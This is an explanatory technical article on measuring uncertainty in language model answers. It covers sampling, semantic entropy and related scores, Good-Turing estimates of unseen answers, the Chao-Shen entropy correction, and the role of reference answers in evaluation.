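# Quantifying uncertainty in language model answers with and without reference answers

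## What are unseen answers, and where do reference answers come in?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by drawing words at random according to probabilities they compute, so a model may give different answers to the same question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D, even though only the random seed has changed.

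Uncertainty quantification aims to turn such variation into a number that can be used to detect wrong answers. Many of its methods for free text ask the model the same question several times, typically about ten, and measure how much the answers differ. This sample is small, so it can miss other answers the model could have given. These are the unseen answers.

One question about unseen answers is how likely the model is to give a new answer if asked again. Another is how likely it is that the correct answer has not come up yet. The first question is only about the model, but the second is also about the world, so settling it requires a reference answer, which is an answer that people accept as correct.

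### How a model samples an answer

A model builds its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. The sampling program draws one token, appends it and repeats, until it draws the marker that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer $s=(t_1,\dots,t_N)$ to a question $x$ is the product of these steps:

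$$p(s\mid x)=\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},x)\Big]\cdot p(\text{end}\mid t_1,\dots,t_N,x)$$

*On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda, 2025) gives a small example in which a model is asked where St. Peter's Basilica and the Sistine Chapel are. The model starts with "vatican" with probability 0.8, then either stops with probability 0.6 or continues with "city" with probability 0.4. So the answer "vatican" has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and "vatican city" has probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The remaining 0.2 belongs to strings not yet sampled.

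The sampling program's settings change these numbers. A low temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and other settings discard unlikely tokens. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 but allowed only the 50 most probable tokens at each step, with a further cutoff at 90% of cumulative probability. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) distinguish the distribution that the model's own token probabilities define from the one that the sampling program produces. Nobody can read the second distribution directly. From here on, "answer distribution" means this second one, the probabilities with which a model, under fixed sampling settings, gives each possible answer to a question.

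Reasoning models write a long stretch of intermediate text, or trace, before they answer. Each trace leads to its own probabilities over final answers, and the answer distribution averages over all the traces the model might have written. There are too many to list, so *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average by sampling many continuations and recording the final answer of each. According to *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026), the uncertainty that matters is the uncertainty over answers after this averaging. The token probabilities of a final answer after a single trace describe only that trace.

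Repeated sampling reveals only part of the distribution because an answer with probability $p$ is absent from $n$ independent draws with probability $(1-p)^n$. Ten draws have a 35% chance of missing an answer that the model gives one time in ten, and a 60% chance of missing one that it gives one time in twenty. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) works through the case of $K$ equally likely types, where the formula becomes $(1-1/K)^n$, or roughly $e^{-n/K}$. With twenty equally likely answers and ten draws, about twelve answers stay unseen on average.

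Fisher, Corbet and Williams faced the same problem in 1943 with animal species missing from their samples, and in 1953 Good linked the number of things seen once to the probability of seeing something new.

Real answer distributions are usually uneven, and small samples can still miss some answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, considered a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common answer is half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely, and so on. With more than four distinct answers, ten draws from this distribution should miss at least one on average. More draws would help, but each requires another generation and more comparisons between answers, which is why McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, describe about ten as the usual number.

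### Grouping answers by meaning

So far "answer" has meant an exact string, which is a poor unit because different strings can mean the same thing. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) imagine asking a model for the capital of France. It replies "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. These three strings express only two meanings, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A meaning class is a group of strings that mean the same thing, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its strings.

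Kuhn and colleagues use entailment to decide which answers belong together. One statement entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second, and two answers share a class only if each entails the other. For example, "launched on 1 October 1998" and "launched in 1998" belong to different classes because the first entails the second but the second does not entail the first. The check also has to include the question, because "Paris" is not a statement without a question such as "What is the capital of France?"

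The first answer starts the first class. A classifier then compares each later answer with one member of every existing class, in both directions, and labels each direction as entailment, neutral or contradiction. If both labels are entailment, the answer joins that class. If it matches no class, it starts a new one. One member per class is enough because if A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. Ten answers require comparing at most 45 pairs.

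Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their classifier was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about given passages. McCabe and colleagues tested a newer classifier on questions that have several acceptable answers. Where a human annotator saw more than one meaning among the answers, the classifier agreed with the annotator on 85% of pairs, which is decent but leaves enough disagreement to keep in mind.

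The method can go wrong even when the classifier makes no mistake. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave the full date and one gave only the year. The strict two-way test put them in separate groups, so the method flagged a probable error where there was none. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) instead groups answers by the distance between numerical representations of their text. McCabe and colleagues note that, with such methods in general, similar representations don't guarantee the same meaning. For example, "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" look very close, but only one of them is the right answer.

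A made-up sample will serve for the rest of the discussion. Ten answers to one question fall into five meaning classes:

| Meaning class | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

D and E are singletons, classes that appear exactly once, and B and C are doubletons, classes that appear exactly twice. The observed shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. They add up to one, so using them as the true probabilities (a plug-in estimate) leaves no probability for unseen answers. The Good-Turing estimate, the standard way to estimate the unseen probability from counts, is based on the number of singletons, so grouping errors can change it. If D were just A with an exact date attached, the correct counts would be 5, 2, 2 and 1. There would be one singleton instead of two, which would halve the estimate.

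### Missing mass and the missing correct answer

Write $\pi(c\mid x)$ for the probability of meaning class $c$ under the answer distribution, and $N_c$ for the number of times the class appears in the sample. The missing mass is the total probability of everything not yet sampled:

$$M=\sum_{c}\pi(c\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[N_c=0]$$

The bracket equals 1 for an unseen class and 0 for a seen one. As McCabe and Huang point out, $M$ is also the probability that the next draw falls into a class that has not appeared before. One minus the missing mass is the sample coverage. (The earlier paper by McCabe and colleagues gives the same name to the share of *classes* seen, which is a different quantity. Five classes out of six make 83%, whether the sixth is common or vanishingly rare.)

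Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues take the same sum over strings instead of over meaning classes. The result is never smaller, because every string in an unseen class is itself unseen, and a class that has already appeared may also contain unseen strings. In the Vatican example, the missing mass over strings is 0.2. If half of that belongs to other ways of saying "the Vatican", the missing mass over meaning classes is 0.1.

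Now the correct answer. Let $p(c\mid x)$ be the probability that class $c$ is the correct one. The probability that the correct answer is unsampled is then

$$Q=\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[N_c=0]$$

This is the same sum with different weights. Except by coincidence, $M$ and $Q$ are equal only if $\pi$ and $p$ are equal, that is, if the model gives each answer exactly as often as that answer is correct.

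The two are easy to confuse. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes $\pi$ from $p$ when it sets up the problem. For its theory, it then assumes that they are identical and defines missing mass as the chance that the true answer is not in the sample. For the practical algorithm, it drops that assumption and defines missing mass as the total probability of unseen labels. Each definition is fine in its own setting, and the practical algorithm's guarantee does not need $\pi$ and $p$ to be equal, because it comes from questions with reference answers. But a reader who applies the first definition in the second setting will mistake a statement about the model for a statement about the truth.

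The assumption is also very strong. For a question with a single correct answer, $p$ assigns all its probability to that answer. If $\pi$ matched $p$, the model would always be right, and there would be no errors to detect.

Suppose the missing mass behind the ten-answer sample is 0.2, though nobody would know this in practice. The counts are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 in each of the following three cases. If A is correct, the correct answer is already in the sample and $Q=0$. If the correct answer is a sixth class F that the model gives occasionally, $Q=1$, and more sampling would eventually produce it. If the model never gives the correct answer, $Q=1$ again, but no amount of sampling will produce it.

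The problem is worse when a model gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, because the missing mass may be close to zero even though the correct answer is absent. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases. Their method targets confabulations, which they define as errors that are arbitrary and change with the random seed, not errors that a model has learned consistently from bad data.

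For some models and some kinds of question, the two quantities could still well agree on average, so that among many questions with a missing mass near 0.2, the correct answer is absent from about a fifth of the samples. Checking this requires reference answers.

### Three uses of reference answers

One can use a question's reference answer to compute that question's score, for example by checking whether the answer is among the ten samples or how large its class is. This makes sense only for questions whose answers are already known, since anyone who had the reference answer to a new question would not need the score.

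Such questions are also used for calibration. Noorani and colleagues took sets of 250 to 300 questions and calibrated on half of each set. They computed a score for the reference answer to each calibration question, derived a cut-off from those scores and applied it to the other half. This is a form of conformal prediction, which builds sets of answers that contain the correct answer at a chosen rate.

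Methods can also learn from reference answers in less formal ways. Farquhar and colleagues compared their method with two that do. One was a classifier trained to predict from the model's internal state whether its answer would be right, and the other was a prompt that shows the model up to 20 solved examples. The classifier did worse when the new questions came from a different dataset than the training questions. Calibration always carries this risk, because it depends on the old questions resembling the new ones.

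A reference-free score avoids that dependence by using only what the model produces for the question at hand. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how widely the model's answer distribution spreads over meaning classes. Reference answers may still have been used to design such a score, even if computing it requires none. Kuhn and colleagues used them to find that semantic entropy predicted errors best at a sampling temperature of 0.5, so anyone who adopts that setting relies indirectly on those answers.

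The third use of reference answers is to judge a method afterwards, and reference-free scores need them for this as much as other scores do. In the usual test, researchers draw about ten answers at temperature 1 and compute the score from them. They draw one more answer at a low temperature, often 0.1, as the model's best guess. A judge, usually another language model, compares this guess with the reference answer and marks it right or wrong. Even Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues, who aimed to compute their score without ground truth, tested it on 500 questions with reference answers.

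The most common summary of such a test is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 1 if every wrong answer scores higher than every right one, and random scores give 0.5 on average. For example, if two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

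AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten leaves it unchanged, so a method can do well on it even when its scores are badly off as probabilities. McCabe and Huang note that their test does not strictly measure how well a method estimates entropy. The method that did best in it estimates the number of distinct meanings instead.

Errors by the judge that marks the answers can distort an evaluation of uncertainty scores. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 (91%) used an automated judge, and 14 of those had checked it against people. About 60% of the 67 papers reported AUROC. According to *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025), judge errors that are random and unrelated to the uncertainty score add noise to AUROC but don't bias it, while errors that correlate with the score skew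 the ranking of methods. Answer length can create such a correlation if long answers both raise the score and mislead the judge. In their own experiments with seven scores, Ilia and Aziz found that judge errors affected the most informative scores most. With a poor judge, the score that was best by human marking often ranked fourth to sixth.

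## What do scores without reference answers measure?

Most reference-free scores measure how widely a model's answers spread, and many of them start from entropy. The surprise of an answer with probability $p$ is $-\log p$, which is zero for a certain answer and grows as the answer gets rarer. Entropy is the average surprise. Predictive entropy takes this average over exact strings:

$$\mathrm{PE}(x)=-\sum_{s}p(s\mid x)\log p(s\mid x)$$

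Logarithms here and below are natural, so entropy is measured in nats. Entropy is 0 for a model that always writes the same string and $\log K$ for a model that picks among $K$ strings with equal probability, which is 0.69 nats for two strings and 2.30 for ten.

Nobody can list every string a model might write, so researchers average $-\log p(s\mid x)$ over the sampled answers, which requires their token probabilities. Unsampled strings don't bias this average if the answers come from the same distribution as the probabilities, because a rare string seldom appears but adds a large term when it does. However, the average is noisy because, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, low-probability sentences dominate it, and ten answers contain few of them.

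An answer's surprise also grows with its length. If every token has probability 0.8, a five-token answer has a surprise of 1.12 nats and a twenty-token answer has 4.46. Length normalisation divides the surprise by the number of tokens, which gives 0.22 for both. Farquhar and colleagues use it but concede that it has little theoretical justification. It treats long answers as no more uncertain than short ones, although they sometimes are.

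### From strings to meanings

Predictive entropy also counts every rewording as uncertainty. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages the surprise over meaning classes instead:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}\pi(c\mid x)\log \pi(c\mid x)$$

In their capital-of-France example, predictive entropy is 0.94 nats, and merging the two Paris strings brings it down to 0.33.

The class probabilities have to come from the sample. Later papers generally follow the 2024 version by Farquhar and colleagues, which adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers $s_1,\dots,s_n$ in each class and divides by the total:

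$$\hat\pi(c\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\in c}\tilde p(s_i\mid x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde p(s_i\mid x)},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(x)\approx-\sum_{c\ \text{seen}}\hat\pi(c\mid x)\log\hat\pi(c\mid x)$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the length-normalised probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The division is necessary because these values can add up to more than one. In the Vatican example, counting the end marker as a token, length normalisation raises "vatican" from 0.48 to 0.69 and "vatican city" from 0.32 to 0.68, so these two answers alone add up to about 1.4.

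(The 2023 paper printed a different estimator, the plain average of $-\log p(c\mid x)$ over the classes seen, and called it unbiased. As printed, it gives a rare class the same weight as a common one. In the Paris example it comes to 1.20 nats instead of 0.33 once both classes have turned up.)

For models that don't reveal token probabilities, Farquhar and colleagues proposed discrete semantic entropy. It is a plug-in estimate that uses only the share of answers in each class:

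$$\mathrm{DSE}(x)=-\sum_{c\ \text{seen}}\frac{N_c}{n}\log\frac{N_c}{n}$$

For the ten-answer sample, with counts 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, the score is 0.37 + 0.64 + 0.46 = 1.47 nats. The second term covers both classes with two answers, and the third covers both classes with one. Five equally common classes would give 1.61. If D belonged with A, the score would be 1.22, so a single grouping mistake can change it by a quarter of a nat.

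### Where the missing mass goes

Both estimates make the observed classes sum to one, and so discard the missing mass. Suppose again that the missing mass $M$ behind the ten answers is 0.2, and that the model gives A to E with probabilities 0.32, 0.16, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08. Dividing by their sum, 0.8, gives 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the estimate is 1.47 nats as before. The true entropy has three parts:

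$$\mathrm{SE}=(1-M)\,H_{\text{seen}}+M\,H_{\text{unseen}}+h(M)$$

$H_{\text{seen}}$ and $H_{\text{unseen}}$ are the entropies of the seen and unseen classes after the division. The last term, $h(M)=-M\log M-(1-M)\log(1-M)$, is the uncertainty about which of the two groups an answer falls into. The true entropy is 1.68 nats if all the missing mass belongs to one class F, and 2.28 nats if twenty equally likely classes share it. The estimate is $H_{\text{seen}}$ alone, which is 1.47 nats in both cases.

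Token probabilities don't prevent this. Those of the two Vatican strings show that 0.2 is missing, but dividing by the total erases that information. McCabe and colleagues used semantic entropy from a hundred answers as a stand-in for the truth, and found that both forms come out too low on average at the usual sample sizes, by similar amounts. (Corrections for unseen classes exist.)

The discrete score cannot distinguish between questions at its extremes. If each of ten answers falls in its own class, the score is always $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats, however close in meaning the answers are. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) argue in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* that this matters more as models write longer answers. In their experiments, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.1 words per answer, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama-2-7B. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, answer length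 and the number of classes had a rank correlation of 0.83.

At the other extreme, ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, whether they are correct or repeat the same mistake. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *Semantic Energy* that in some datasets nearly half of such unanimous answers are wrong. Their method uses logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each token before turning them into probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so entropy, which is computed from probabilities, doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits. Semantic Energy averages the negative logits of the tokens in an answer, on the theory that a model produces higher logits for material it was well trained on. This separates some unanimous mistakes from unanimous correct answers. But the level may not mean the same thing in every model, since the usual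 training objective depends only on the probabilities.

High entropy does not necessarily mean that a model's answers are wrong, either. McCabe and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Name a continent on Earth". If a model named each of the seven continents equally often, its entropy would be $\log 7$, or 1.95 nats, even though every answer would be correct.

Researchers disagree about what kind of uncertainty these scores capture. Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that more knowledge would not remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough. According to Ma and colleagues, semantic entropy reflects only the aleatoric kind. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of meaning-based entropy, and compares the meanings of candidate tokens to isolate the epistemic kind. Farquhar and colleagues don't try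 to separate the two. That seems wise for a score based on one model's samples, because a lack of knowledge and a question with several right answers can produce the same counts.

### Counting classes

The simplest alternative to entropy is the number of classes in the sample, which is 5 in the running example. With ten answers per question, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 3.89 classes on the TriviaQA questions that their model got wrong and 1.89 on those it got right. The number of classes does not reflect how many answers fall in each class. Ten answers split 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 and ten split 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 both give five classes, though their entropies are 1.23 and 1.61 nats.

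It also inherits the strict yes-or-no test of whether two answers mean the same. Lin, Trivedi and Sun softened that test in *Generating with Confidence* (2023). Their score, $U_{\text{EigV}}$, treats the answers as points in a network and gives each pair a weight $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions. Write $W$ for the matrix of weights and $D$ for the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The score uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the normalised Laplacian, a matrix that encodes how well connected the network is:

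$$L=I-D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2},\qquad U_{\text{EigV}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\,1-\lambda_i)$$

If every weight is 1 within a class and 0 between classes, each class contributes one eigenvalue of 0 and all other eigenvalues are 1, so the sum equals the number of classes. Weights between 0 and 1 give fractional counts. If each answer has weight 1 with itself, two answers with weight $w$ between them count as $2/(1+w)$ classes. In the BSkyB example, entailment holds in only one direction, so $w$ is about 0.5 and the pair counts as about 1.33 classes instead of 2.

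McCabe and colleagues note that $U_{\text{EigV}}$ can be smaller than the number of classes already seen, so it is not a reliable estimate of how many answers the model has, including unseen ones.

### Degrees of similarity

Kernel language entropy applies the same softening to entropy. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) write in *Kernel Language Entropy* that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as strongly as from "house". Their method labels each pair of answers in both directions, scores each label 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral or 0 for contradiction, and adds the two scores to get a weight. It uses the weights to build the unnormalized Laplacian $L=D-W$ and the heat kernel $K=e^{-tL}$. Each entry of $K$ describes how much heat would flow from one answer to another in time $t$ if the weights were the conductances of wires between answers.

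After rescaling so that its diagonal sums to one, the matrix has eigenvalues that are never negative and also sum to one, like probabilities. The score is their entropy, which physicists call von Neumann entropy:

$$\mathrm{KLE}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i$$

For two answers with similarity $r$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the eigenvalues are $(1+r)/2$ and $(1-r)/2$. The entropy is 0.69 nats when the answers are unrelated, the same as for two equally common classes. It falls to 0.56 at a similarity of 0.5 and to 0 at full similarity. Semantic entropy is the special case in which the matrix has one uniform block per class.

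One way to choose $t$ is to tune it on questions with reference answers, but the score would then depend partly on those answers. Nikitin and colleagues also chose $t$ without reference answers, by adding connections to artificial networks one by one and ruling out values of $t$ at which the entropy collapsed too quickly. Both approaches led to similar results.

Nguyen and colleagues dropped the classes and the network altogether. Their semantic nearest-neighbour entropy compares each answer $a_i$ with all the others:

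$$\mathrm{SNNE}(x)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(\frac{f(a_i,a_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $f$ is any measure of similarity, and a small $\tau$ makes the closest answers dominate the inner sum. For one choice of $f$, the score reduces to discrete semantic entropy. ROUGE-L with $\tau=1$ worked best. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed. With these settings, ten identical answers score −3.30, and ten answers with no words in common score −2.46. These scores can rank questions, but they don't measure the entropy of the answer distribution.

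Word overlap also works poorly on the sotorasib answers, because "The target of sotorasib is KRAS G12C" shares six of its seven words with the same sentence ending in "G12D". Kernel language entropy should handle this pair better if the classifier labels the two sentences a contradiction.

The later *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) sorts the sampled answers into a tree of groups and subgroups. It picks the tree that compresses the answers best and measures the entropy that remains. With a single-layer tree, it can reproduce semantic entropy. All these refinements describe the sampled answers in more detail, but none adds a term for the answers outside the sample.

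### One greedy answer

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) proposes a score that needs no random sampling. The model writes one answer greedily, taking the most likely token at every step, and the score is the negative log-probability of that answer:

$$\text{G-NLL}(x)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\max_{y_t}\,p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

In the Vatican example, the greedy answer is "vatican", with probability 0.48 and a score of 0.73 nats. The quantity of interest is the probability of the most likely string, but finding that string requires a search. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes the greedy answer as a very efficient approximation. However, greedy decoding can miss the most likely string. Suppose a model starts with one word 60% of the time and then splits evenly among three endings, and starts with another word 40% of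 the time and always ends the same way. Greedy decoding produces an answer with probability 0.2 and misses the answer with probability 0.4. Length normalisation can make the approximation worse.

Missing mass over strings is straightforward here. The greedy string has probability 0.48, so all other strings together have probability 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. But that figure includes rewordings of the greedy answer as well as answers with a different meaning. Counting "vatican city" as the same answer raises the probability of the meaning to at least 0.8 and would lower the score to 0.22 or less.

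### Asking the model

Kadavath and colleagues introduced another method, P(True), in 2022. As Farquhar and colleagues describe it, the model first samples several answers. In a new prompt, it is then shown these answers along with its best answer, and asked whether the best answer is true or false. The confidence score is the probability of the token for "true". If token probabilities are hidden, one can ask the question repeatedly and count how often the model answers "true".

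This score is meant to measure correctness rather than how much the answers vary, so a model could give the same answer ten times and still judge it false. But the model is judging its own answers, so a misconception that led to a wrong answer may well lead the model to judge it true. The procedure also doesn't ensure that answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. The version that Farquhar and colleagues tested requires reference answers because its prompt includes solved examples.

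### Access and number of answers

The scores also differ in what they require from the model. The last column gives typical numbers from the experiments.

| Score | Access | Answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | token probabilities | 10 |
| Semantic entropy | text and token probabilities | 10 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | text only | 10 |
| Number of classes | text only | 10 |
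| $U_{\text{EigV}}$ | text only | 20 |
| Kernel language entropy, heat kernel | text only | 10 |
| Semantic nearest-neighbour entropy | text only | 10 |
| G-NLL | token probabilities | 1, greedy |
| P(True) | probability of one token, or repeated verdicts | 10, plus the answer to be judged |

Kernel language entropy and semantic nearest-neighbour entropy also have versions that add token probabilities. Every score that compares sampled answers needs a temperature above zero, because at zero the model gives the same answer each time.

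## How can unseen answers be estimated from counts alone?

If every meaning in a sample has come up several times, the model probably has few others to give, but if most have come up only once, there are probably more to come. The Good-Turing estimate turns this intuition into a number. In *Besting Good–Turing*, Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025) trace the estimate to I. J. Good's wartime code-breaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

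### Leaving out one answer at a time

If the ten-answer sample, with counts 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 for classes A to E, had stopped at nine answers, the tenth would have been new only if it came from D or E, which have one answer each. An answer from A would have matched three earlier answers, and an answer from B or C would have matched one.

The draws are independent and come from the same distribution, so any of the ten answers could equally well have come last. Leaving out each one in turn therefore gives ten equally good tests, and two of them turn up a new class. The estimate is 2/10, or 0.2. In general, with $f_1$ singletons among $n$ answers,

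$$\hat M=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

This estimates the chance that another answer would have a new meaning. It does not show whether the correct answer is already among A to E.

To see how good the estimate is on average, consider a class with probability $\pi_c$. It turns up exactly once in $n$ draws with probability $n\pi_c(1-\pi_c)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over classes and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right]=\sum_c \pi_c(1-\pi_c)^{n-1}$$

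The right-hand side is the expected missing mass after $n-1$ draws, because $(1-\pi_c)^{n-1}$ is the chance that $n-1$ draws all miss class $c$. The estimate is therefore correct on average for a sample with one fewer answer. *Forking* (2026) applies the same identity to the words that can follow a given text and notes that the estimate is always 1 with a single draw.

For the full sample, the estimate is slightly too high on average, because the last answer may have revealed a new meaning. The bias is $\sum_c \pi_c\cdot\pi_c(1-\pi_c)^{n-1}$. The factor $\pi_c(1-\pi_c)^{n-1}$ never exceeds $1/n$ and the weights $\pi_c$ add up to one, so the bias lies between 0 and $1/n$. With ten answers, it is at most about 0.04, which occurs when the model's answers have ten equally likely meanings.

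Some statisticians have tried to remove even this. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) explains that Good-Turing is unbiased in a model where the sample size itself is random, but not when the sample size is fixed, and describes a minimal-bias alternative for the fixed case. Writing $f_i$ for the number of classes that appear exactly $i$ times, it is

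$$\frac{f_1}{n}-\frac{f_2}{\binom{n}{2}}+\frac{f_3}{\binom{n}{3}}-\dots$$

On the ten-answer sample, this gives 0.2 − 2/45 − 1/210, or about 0.15. The minimal-bias estimate is less biased than plain Good-Turing, but it had a larger typical error when McCabe and Huang simulated samples of ten from eight families of distributions. This was true in every family, whether or not there were more classes than draws.

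### How far off is it?

The larger problem is chance. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, derived a formula for the average squared error that needs only the expected numbers of singletons and doubletons:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat M-M)^2\big]\approx\frac1n\left[\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}f_2}{n}+\frac{\mathbb{E}f_1}{n}\left(1-\frac{\mathbb{E}f_1}{n}\right)\right]$$

The ten-answer sample has two of each. Using these counts in place of the expected ones gives (0.4 + 0.16)/10 = 0.056. The typical error is the square root, about 0.24, which is larger than the estimate of 0.2.

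Skorski also proved that the average squared error is never much more than $0.608/n$. The worst case has slightly more equally likely classes than draws, or about twelve classes for ten draws. The square root of $0.608/n$ is 0.25 for ten answers and falls to 0.1 at about 61. These figures leave out terms of order $1/n^2$, which may matter at ten answers, but they are consistent with simulations by McCabe and Huang, in which the typical error of Good-Turing was between 0.14 and 0.24, depending on the distribution.

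A guarantee for a single sample requires far more answers. McAllester and Ortiz proved the ingredients for one in 2003, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, state it in this form. For any distribution and any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least $1-\gamma$:

$$|M-\hat M|\le\frac1n+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

The first term covers the bias, and the second covers how much the missing mass and the estimate each vary from sample to sample. Changing one answer changes the number of singletons by at most two, so it moves the estimate by at most $2/n$. By a standard inequality, this limits how far the estimate strays from its average.

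For 95% confidence, $\gamma$ is 0.05 and $\ln(4/\gamma)$ is 4.38. With ten answers, the bound is 0.1 + 1.60 = 1.70. This is uninformative because the missing mass and its estimate both lie between 0 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 1. The bound first drops below 1 at 28 answers. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes roughly 2,600 answers, and sorting that many by meaning could require more than three million pairwise comparisons. Kalai and colleagues use the bound for large collections of training data, where such numbers are not a problem.

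The bound is loose because it has to hold for every distribution. But ten answers leave considerable uncertainty even in the simplest case. If all ten have the same meaning, there are no singletons and the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is 0. Yet a model that gives its most common answer only 74% of the time will give it ten times in a row in about one sample in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a missing mass of 0.26 is hard to rule out after a unanimous sample.

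At the other extreme, ten different meanings give an estimate of 1, which can't be right either because the meanings already seen must have some probability.

Averages over many questions are much more reliable, because the chance errors on different questions tend to cancel. If the typical error on one question is 0.24, the chance error in the average over 400 questions is about 0.01. Averaging does not remove the bias of up to 0.04. So ten answers per question may be enough to estimate how often a model would give a new answer across a whole test set, but not for a particular question.

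### Correcting the entropy

Discrete semantic entropy, which treats the missing mass as zero, is 1.47 nats for the ten-answer sample. In 2003, Chao and Shen proposed a correction for measuring species diversity from small samples. It starts from the Good-Turing estimate.

They first set aside probability for the unseen classes. The estimated sample coverage is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so they multiply each observed share by 0.8. The shares 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.32, 0.16, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08. Summing $-p\log p$ over these gives 1.36 nats, less than before, because the terms for the unseen classes are still missing.

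The second step makes up for those absent terms by giving more weight to classes that were likely to be missed. A class with probability 0.08 turns up in ten draws with probability $1-0.92^{10}$, or 0.57. For every such class in a sample, then, there are on average about 0.75 others like it that the sample missed. Dividing its term by 0.57 lets it stand in for them. With $\hat p_c$ for the observed share of class $c$, the full formula is

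$$\hat H_{\text{CS}}=-\sum_{c\ \text{seen}}\frac{\hat C\hat p_c\log(\hat C\hat p_c)}{1-(1-\hat C\hat p_c)^n},\qquad \hat C=1-\frac{f_1}{n}$$

| Class | Adjusted share $p$ | $-p\log p$ | Chance of appearing in ten draws | Corrected term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.365 | 0.979 | 0.372 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.293 | 0.825 | 0.355 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.293 | 0.825 | 0.355 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.566 | 0.357 |
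| E | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.566 | 0.357 |

The corrected terms add up to about 1.80 nats. In the two cases considered earlier, where the missing mass was 0.2, the true entropy was 1.68 nats with one unseen class and 2.28 with twenty. The corrected estimate is slightly too high for the first case and much too low for the second. Because the counts are the same in both cases, the correction gives the same estimate for each.

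If the true probabilities were known, the second step would give the correct value on average, because dividing each class's term by its chance of appearing makes up for the samples that miss the class. In practice the probabilities are estimates, and the division magnifies their errors most for the rarest classes.

The five terms in the last column of the table are nearly equal, although A is four times as common as D. With ten draws, any class with an adjusted share between 5% and 40% contributes between 0.35 and 0.38 nats. If all the classes seen fall in this range, the Chao-Shen estimate is close to 0.36 times their number and depends very little on the coverage. For this sample, setting the coverage to 1 in the formula also gives 1.80 nats, and setting it to 0.5 gives 1.81.

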